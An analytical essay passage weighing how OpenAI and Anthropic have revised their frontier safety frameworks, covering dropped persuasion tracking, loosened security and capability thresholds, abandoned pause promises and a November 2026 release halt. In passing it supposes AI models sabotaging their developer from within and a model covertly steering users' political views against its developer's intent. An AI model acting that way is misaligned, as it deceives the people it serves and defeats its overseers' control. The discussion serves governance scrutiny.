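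OpenAI's limits on campaigning and lobbying are modest evidence against the commercial explanation, since they exclude the customers who would pay most directly for political persuasion. But the lost revenue is probably small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and the limits also protect it from scandal.

The commercial incentive is more direct for emotional reliance, because people who depend on ChatGPT use it often. Yet OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* names reliance as one of three areas of safety work in a model update, along with self-harm and conditions such as psychosis. The company also added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which will reduce use if they work. In December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*, Altman cited models' effect on mental health when he announced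 a search for a head of preparedness. OpenAI evidently regards the problem as serious, but its framework sets no threshold at which reliance would delay a release.

### Harmful manipulation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document from May 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The term covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public. These make up much of what OpenAI had removed from its tracked risks a year earlier.

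The document defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says its approach remains "exploratory" because the risk area is so new, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The preference for monitoring is consistent with what the company said in 2025, which makes that part of its rationale more credible.

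The claim of novelty is harder to accept. In 2023 OpenAI published four levels of persuasion risk, gave a reason for each, and rated models against them. It has also written tiers for loss of control, another poorly understood risk, though it describes most of them as exploratory. It could draft provisional tiers for persuasion in the same way. OpenAI wrote the document partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, but the document appears to fall short of the code because it has no measurable tiers for persuasion.

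In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The wording excludes ordinary advertising and honest argument, which avoids much of the ambiguity that OpenAI's defenders complained about. Google DeepMind introduced the threshold even though it said it still needed to understand and measure the risk better.

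The comparison with Google weakens OpenAI's rationale, but it also weakens the commercial explanation. Google earns most of its money from advertising and has at least as much to gain from persuasive products. If that incentive were enough to keep manipulation out of a framework, Google should have left it out too. However, a threshold requires little of a developer until its models reach it, so Google's decision to include one is only weak evidence of greater concern.

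### How persuasive models had become by 2026

Since OpenAI's decision, researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

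Relative to that group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and still 4.1 points more after the debaters had trained against the AI. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

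The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the trained debaters. Worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

By OpenAI's 2023 standard, these models are well above Medium in text conversations, since they are much more persuasive than a random person. Nobody can say whether they have reached High, because OpenAI never specified how to test for a "country-wide change agent". They are nowhere near Critical. After talking to a model, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it, and people give up little by changing their minds about a policy.

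The models' effect also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse belief in the conspiracy theories that models had promoted. These findings support OpenAI's apparent judgement that persuasion is usually remediable, although a temporary change in opinion can still decide an election if the vote takes place before it fades.

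A field experiment gives OpenAI more support. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used a normal chatbot, and a third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users debate it.

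Others have also noticed a gap between AI's persuasiveness in lab studies and its effects in the real world. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes persuasive ability as much less well understood than ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. OpenAI's criteria call for tests that closely track severe harm, and a test that overstates a model's everyday influence many times over would not meet them.

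But the hidden chatbot also illustrates a danger that usage rules cannot address, because OpenAI's limits on political campaigning apply to its customers. A customer running a propaganda campaign could not secretly change what ordinary ChatGPT users hear, but OpenAI could, and perhaps a model acting against its developer's intentions could too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies may gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A 1-point shift would matter in a close election if it reached most voters.

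### What the case supports

The 2026 results make OpenAI's decision look better than it did at the time, but they cannot show why the company made it. Dropping persuasion from the tracked list should barely change the odds used earlier (a multiplier close to 1), because other developers did not track it, its harms are mostly gradual, and a developer that put safety first might well have concentrated on biological weapons instead.

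The missing research category and the missing tiers are stronger evidence. OpenAI could have included both with little effort, and neither would have delayed a release by itself. A company worried about persuasion but unsure how to measure it had good reason to keep studying it under the Safety Advisory Group's oversight. Multiplying the odds by about 2 for the pair seems fair, since a single judgement that manipulation was not worth much effort could explain both. A reader who began at even odds would then assign a 67% probability to the claim that OpenAI puts its own convenience ahead of guarding against gradual political harm. This is weak evidence of what the company would do when faced with a biological or cyber threat.

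The evidence fits the explanation that OpenAI concentrates on sudden physical and technical disasters and includes political manipulation in its safety documents mainly when regulators ask it to. It does not establish that OpenAI dropped persuasion to make money. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will test the first explanation. Constantin reported that the rewrite followed a cybersecurity breach and concerns about Astra, neither of which involved persuasion. If OpenAI restores the category anyway, without a legal duty, the odds between the two explanations should move back towards even.

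## Anthropic's changes to security requirements and capability thresholds

Unlike OpenAI, which removed a whole risk from its framework, Anthropic has kept its main risks but has repeatedly rewritten the requirements for them, sometimes only days or weeks before the old wording would have applied to a model.

This timing could be innocent, because staff read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, and may then find that it is ambiguous or demands something nobody intended. But they may also find that the company is about to break it. Either discovery could lead to a last-minute change, so telling them apart requires looking at what each change did.

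To tell whether a company has loosened or tightened a rule, it helps to imagine situations that the old and new wording treat differently. If in all of them the new wording permits what the old wording forbade, the rule is looser, and if the reverse is true, it is tighter. A clarification settles the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, though the company may have picked the meaning that suits it.

Outsiders can easily apply this test to Anthropic because the company keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on a public page, with redlines (copies that mark every insertion and deletion) for most of the smaller revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The policy also commits Anthropic to logging the changes in each new version. It does not commit Anthropic to giving advance notice, so a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

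### The insider exclusion

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The standard covered theft by criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees, but not by governments that target Anthropic in particular.

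On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to this standard. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The new one, in version 2.2, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, even those not working for a government. "Sophisticated" referred more to access than to skill, and covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against an engineer who decided to copy the weights and sell them to a rival.

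Anthropic called this "a minor revision", but it loosened the requirement. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Its policy at the time barred it from releasing a model without the required safeguards, so if it could not meet the old requirement, it would have had to delay a flagship product.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for almost any request, than from theft of the model, and that few employees would be capable of theft anyway. The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research. For those models, the main danger was that a model would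 sabotage its developer from the inside, which requires no theft.

The argument about weapons depends on a stolen model staying with the thief. If the thief posted the weights online, anyone could run the model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix the leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. Even if few employees could do this, one would be enough. The argument about AI research also has a gap, because a careless rival could use stolen weights to speed up its own research.

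Both arguments were just as strong on 31 March, when Anthropic published version 2.1 without changing the footnote. Anthropic reconsidered within six weeks, most likely because of the approaching release. In version 2.1, it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That promise would have come due around the time of the release. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

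In Anthropic's favour, it published the change and its reasons, and has kept to that reasoning since. Version 3.4 recommends protection against opportunistic theft for models that could help amateurs make known weapons, and reserves protection against malicious employees for models that could automate research. The exclusion also removed a promise without necessarily removing any protection. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for ASL-3 security that included multi-person approval for access to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and fake weights to bait thieves. But it called these descriptions non-binding, and outsiders cannot see how well the controls work or how many employees the exclusion covers.

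Anthropic could have kept the footnote and reported that it fell short. It did something similar in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Even then, it changed the rule to fit its practice, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

The episode is evidence that Anthropic would rather soften a security requirement than delay a major release to meet it. Anthropic had a large and specific incentive to do so, and the date of the change is hard to explain otherwise. But a company that put security first might also have found, while preparing for ASL-3, that it could not honestly promise to stop employees whose jobs require access to the weights. It seems reasonable to multiply the odds that Anthropic has this preference by about 2.5, which would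 take a reader from even odds to about 71%.

### The threshold for AI research

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such a model could bring on other dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. The table shows how the threshold has changed.

| Version | What a model or the company's progress had to reach | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
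| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development. | New threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. | Mostly clarified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. | Loosened, because the lower level disappeared |
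| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress expected without it. | Mostly clarified |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. | Loosened |

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower level. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that models scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, version 3.0 removed the lower level.

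This change was less serious than it looks, because Anthropic kept much of what the removed threshold would have required. If a model had crossed the lower level, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it was dealing with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already started writing such reports without waiting for a model to cross that level, and version 3.0 required regular Risk Reports covering the same risk. In the same version, Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause, a bigger change that the next section examines.

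The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) soon confused readers, some of whom thought that compressing two years of progress into one might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) ruled this out. Anthropic said on its web page that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the changelog "some substantive changes" that brought the text closer to its intent.

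One of those changes made the threshold easier to meet. Under version 3.1, Anthropic could declare it met if the company observed *or expected* a doubled pace. Anthropic relied on the word "expected" seven months later.

### Doubling productivity and doubling progress

In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses to train models and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

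Doubling research staff's productivity would fall far short of that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally for improving methods. If computing power grows as before, the speed at which methods improve rises with the square root of the work done. Doubling the work makes methods improve 1.41 times as fast, so in Anthropic's example they become 3^1.41, or about 4.7, times as efficient in a year. With the usual threefold increase in computing power, the combined improvement is about 14-fold. On the logarithmic scale that the example implies, progress is only 21% faster.

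To reach 81 without extra computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement in one. Tripling the pace of improvement would require 3² = 9 times as much research work. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 now, because the easiest discoveries are made first. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times.

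Other figures are even less related to the threshold. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Shipping more code doesn't necessarily speed up research, let alone make models improve faster. A company can therefore report huge gains in output and still truthfully say that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

Version 3.1 adopted a reading that makes the threshold much harder to meet. It was also the more natural reading of version 3.0, which referred to progress and did not mention productivity, so Anthropic was mostly fair to call the change a clarification.

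The July revision, version 3.4, is different because both of its edits make the threshold harder to meet, and never easier. The first changes the baseline for judging whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The April wording used the pace expected without AI's help, while version 3.4 uses the earlier pace. Suppose AI progress once ran at 10 points a year on some index and would now drop to 5 without AI's help, because good ideas are running out, but AI keeps it at 10. The April threshold could be met, since progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Under version 3.4, the pace would have to reach 20. The second edit requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where the April text required only that it "could".

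Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, with AI improving AI at an ever faster pace. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue without speeding up. This reasoning is coherent, but it means the threshold gives less warning. The company in the hypothetical case already depends on AI for half its progress, and progress could leap ahead if the slowdown ended. Its staff might also struggle to follow what the models were doing. Anthropic covers the danger of sabotage by such models separately, which makes the lost warning less serious.

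The revision took effect on 8 July, and an outside reviewer later found that Anthropic might have crossed even the harder threshold by 15 July. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic had little incentive to raise the threshold, because crossing it no longer committed the company to much. Anthropic declared the harder threshold met four months after the revision.

### The November 2026 determination

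The declaration appeared in an unusual place, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 10 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic was offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before expenses.

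*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

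One day earlier, Anthropic had published Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026) headed part of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The system card covered a single model, while the filing covered where the company's research was heading. METR (2026) also thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary before METR signed off on it. Still, someone who read only the system card would have got a much less alarming impression than an investor who read the filing the next day.

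The best outside evidence supports the determination. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data and staff, for about 11 weeks according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is rough, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

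Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. Zinner found that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which the determination rests. The filing omits the names of the future models and how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

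People with similar information also disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but described it as plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the policy's threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR's assessment came out.

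There is a good case for basing the decision on expectations. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But expectations leave a great deal to the company's discretion, which it could use to declare a threshold either met or not met. Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold met, when it could have cited its current models as a reason to make no declaration.

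The disclosure counts modestly in Anthropic's favour. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such filings, so silence would have been risky. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the share sale prompted the disclosure at least as much as the safety policy did. The news also might not put investors off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. The admission may therefore help to sell shares, which makes it weaker evidence of caution.

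### What followed from the determination

Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its policy lists several things it plans to do at this threshold:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous goals;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
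- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, with an automated system that it compared with its bug bounties for biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for preparing early, but this also meant that crossing the threshold changed little.

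Anthropic's reliance on future models mattered because of the rules on outside review. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not concluded this about any current model. Read literally, the requirement need not apply until a report covers one of the expected models, although METR had already reviewed part of the August report.

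The policy's strongest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. At this threshold, they include security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the most capable governments' highest-priority attacks. The recommendations also include protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive.

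Anthropic excluded these insiders, among others, in May 2025 because, it said, its models at the time did not warrant protection against them. By its own account, the models it now expects will warrant that protection. Its plan to monitor insiders' behaviour provides some of it, but Anthropic has not restored a firm requirement. The 2025 rationale will look sincere if Anthropic builds strong protections against its own senior engineers over the next year; otherwise, it will look like a reason devised to justify one release.

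The determination did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic's promises about development and releases depend partly on its competitors. The next section covers those promises and the halt to general releases in November 2026.

### The weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold applied to a model that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, cause far more damage than COVID-19. The new one applies if a model could do the work of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

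The revision loosened one part of the threshold and tightened another. To cross it, a model must now be able to replace a rare specialist rather than just give significant help, but the potential damage need only be on the scale of COVID-19 rather than far beyond it. Which change matters more depends on what models can do. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model to be below the new threshold "with some uncertainty". The redline shows exactly which words changed, but outsiders would need Anthropic's test results, and probably a biologist, to tell whether the same model would have crossed the old threshold.

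The overall direction of these revisions is more informative than any one of them. If Anthropic were simply learning from experience, it should have found some of its rules too weak, and it has strengthened several. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, demand outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction. But most of the tightening concerned reports and reviews, with the weapons threshold added in March 2025 as an exception, while several of the clearest loosenings concerned requirements that could have delayed a release. The pattern suggests that Anthropic is willing to explain itself but reluctant to accept binding limits. This is some evidence about its priorities, even though it gave a respectable reason for each revision.

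## Promises to pause that depend on competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic publicly promised to pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before a model became too dangerous. This was the strictest limit it has ever accepted. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. It still held back new models in November 2026.

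### How the clauses work

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a commitment if its rivals do not match it. OpenAI's is the most detailed. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers what it would do if another company developed or released a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. The world might then be so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own precautions achieved little. OpenAI could respond by requiring weaker safeguards for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

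- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is changing its requirements.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition keeps two companies that both adopt it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stands at 90 when a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could drop as far as 41. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's move as a reason to drop further, because it would have to stay above 41. But a company without the clause can still give the others a reason to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

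The third condition should prevent such a steep drop, but it measures OpenAI's choice against a world that the rival has already made more dangerous. If terrorists can already get help from one careless company's model, a second such model adds less risk than the first did.

In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI describes the clause slightly more narrowly, mentioning only a rival that releases a risky system. Under the framework, the clause also applies when a rival is still developing one. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim about an unreleased model.

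OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could change a close decision without public notice.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta has little need for a separate clause about competitors, because its "uniquely enable" test arguably no longer applies once a rival's model can do the same thing.

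Anthropic put its clause in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The clause in the second version of the policy was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. From then on, all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, though many people who praised the policy do not seem to have noticed.

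### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, omits this language. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

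Anthropic now publishes two lists in place of the old promise. The first contains the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks adequately. The table, which draws on GovAI's comparison, shows how the main commitments changed.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No promise to pause |
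| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified two levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not raise its own |
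| A rival has better safeguards | No general commitment | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

The second-to-last row matters most because it reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them only if it could point to a careless rival. Now it starts with weaker requirements and adds stronger ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still accepts that safety might have to slow it down only in these two situations, and it judges for itself whether either applies. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments on its own list.

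Some checks remain. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report that explains the decision. Anthropic must also describe in its Risk Reports any gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. In the rewrite, Anthropic gave up a promise about models it had not yet built, but it did not weaken any protection already in place.

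### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it could lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

This argument depends on how likely a pause is to persuade others to slow down, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful developer would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached some powerful technology first, and a careless rival would have a 10% chance. If both race and are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 6%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival doesn't, the risk rises to 10%. But suppose the pause might also persuade the rival and the government to slow down, which would cut the risk to 1%. The pause then reduces the overall risk only if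 the chance of persuading them is above 4 in 9, or about 44%.

The answer is sensitive to how much the race itself raises risk. If competition from the careful company makes the rival hurry, so that the rival's risk is 14% in a race but still 10% without one, the overall risk of racing is 8%. A pause is then worthwhile if it has a better than 22% chance of persuading others. Much of the disagreement about version 3.0 is over how much racing raises the rival's risk and how likely a pause is to persuade others, and nobody has measured either.

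Anthropic is pessimistic about persuading others to pause. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments to a danger, but its tests proved too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that paused on such ambiguous evidence would have trouble convincing anyone else to pause.

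Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such security exists could mean pausing for years.

The promise to pause may also have made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had crossed the AI research threshold, when doing so no longer required a pause, which offers some support for this argument. Removing the requirement makes such an admission easier, but also less useful because the company no longer has to stop.

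Finally, defenders say that the policy was always open to revision and that the footnote had warned readers about competitors. GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it on balance. They thought that if Anthropic kept the promise, it would either fall behind or invoke the footnote, and that invoking the footnote would tempt it to play down the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. They also doubted that the company would have paused under the old policy.

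### The case against

Critics say Anthropic let people rely on a promise and then withdrew it when keeping it was about to become expensive. They do not dispute the company's right to edit its own document.

In the online argument after the rewrite, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as tying the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied to resist the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise, and that it was the main reason to support such policies. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that connected the two. On this view, a commitment that a company can cancel whenever its leaders stop agreeing with it is only a description of the company's current intentions.

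Defenders answered that the critics had given few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for examples, but the general complaint does not depend on them. GovAI, which supports the rewrite, agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years, since a reputation for unusual caution helps with recruitment, regulators and some customers.

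The footnote also gave Anthropic an alternative to deleting the promise. It could have kept the promise, announced that rivals were approaching its thresholds without equivalent protections, and lowered its requirements. That would have committed it to lobbying for regulation and told the public plainly that it was going ahead without safeguards it had once thought necessary. Deleting the promise was quieter. The Risk Reports are supposed to make up for this, but as GovAI points out, a long document that concludes that risks are too high and then defends a release will attract much less attention than a company that stops.

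Anthropic's history suggests that the promise to pause had an effect. The company says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because these filters were treated as a requirement for launching new models. Karnofsky stresses how much effort the safeguards of that period took. A published goal might have had the same effect without the threat of a pause, and version 3.0 relies on that possibility. But Anthropic describes its new goals as non-binding, so a team that falls behind now faces embarrassment rather than a delayed launch.

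GovAI also warns that other companies, which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. It argues too that if the real obstacle was a collective action problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for laws that bind everyone. In February 2026, Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own argument called for.

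The charge of misleading people seems to me stronger than the charge of breaking the policy's terms, which allowed for revision. But the deletion is only moderate evidence about priorities. A company that put revenue first would have been glad to drop the promise, but one that put safety first might also have dropped it if it believed that pausing alone is futile and that impossible requirements distort its judgement. It seems reasonable to multiply by about 1.5 the odds that Anthropic puts its commercial position first when its safeguards are not ready and its rivals are still advancing. A reader who began at 50% would then move to 60%.

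### The halt of November 2026

That belief implies that Anthropic, having deleted its promise to pause, will not pause. The company tested this prediction within the year, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table lists them, based on reports by CyberScoop (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026) and Constantin (*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

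| Measure | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to releases | General release of new frontier models, with some launches pushed back | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers |
| Limits on internal use | One frontier model, which staff could use only in a limited way | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened monitoring; no dates given |
| Delay to training | Pretraining of the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
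| Waiting period | Use of any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Amodei wrote that misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic plans to spend the extra weeks protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

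The six weeks apply to training, while the halt to releases has no end date and could last more or less than six weeks. Some news reports confused the two. CyberScoop, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The halt covers only *general* release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected customers, and it does not affect models already on sale. Research and other development work continue throughout.

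In recent months, Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. The transfers may be the more expensive step, because the first group moved indefinitely, according to Nolan in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

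Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He still rejects a complete pause in AI development because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not develop it first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and said that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not mention competitors, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

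### What the critics say about the halt

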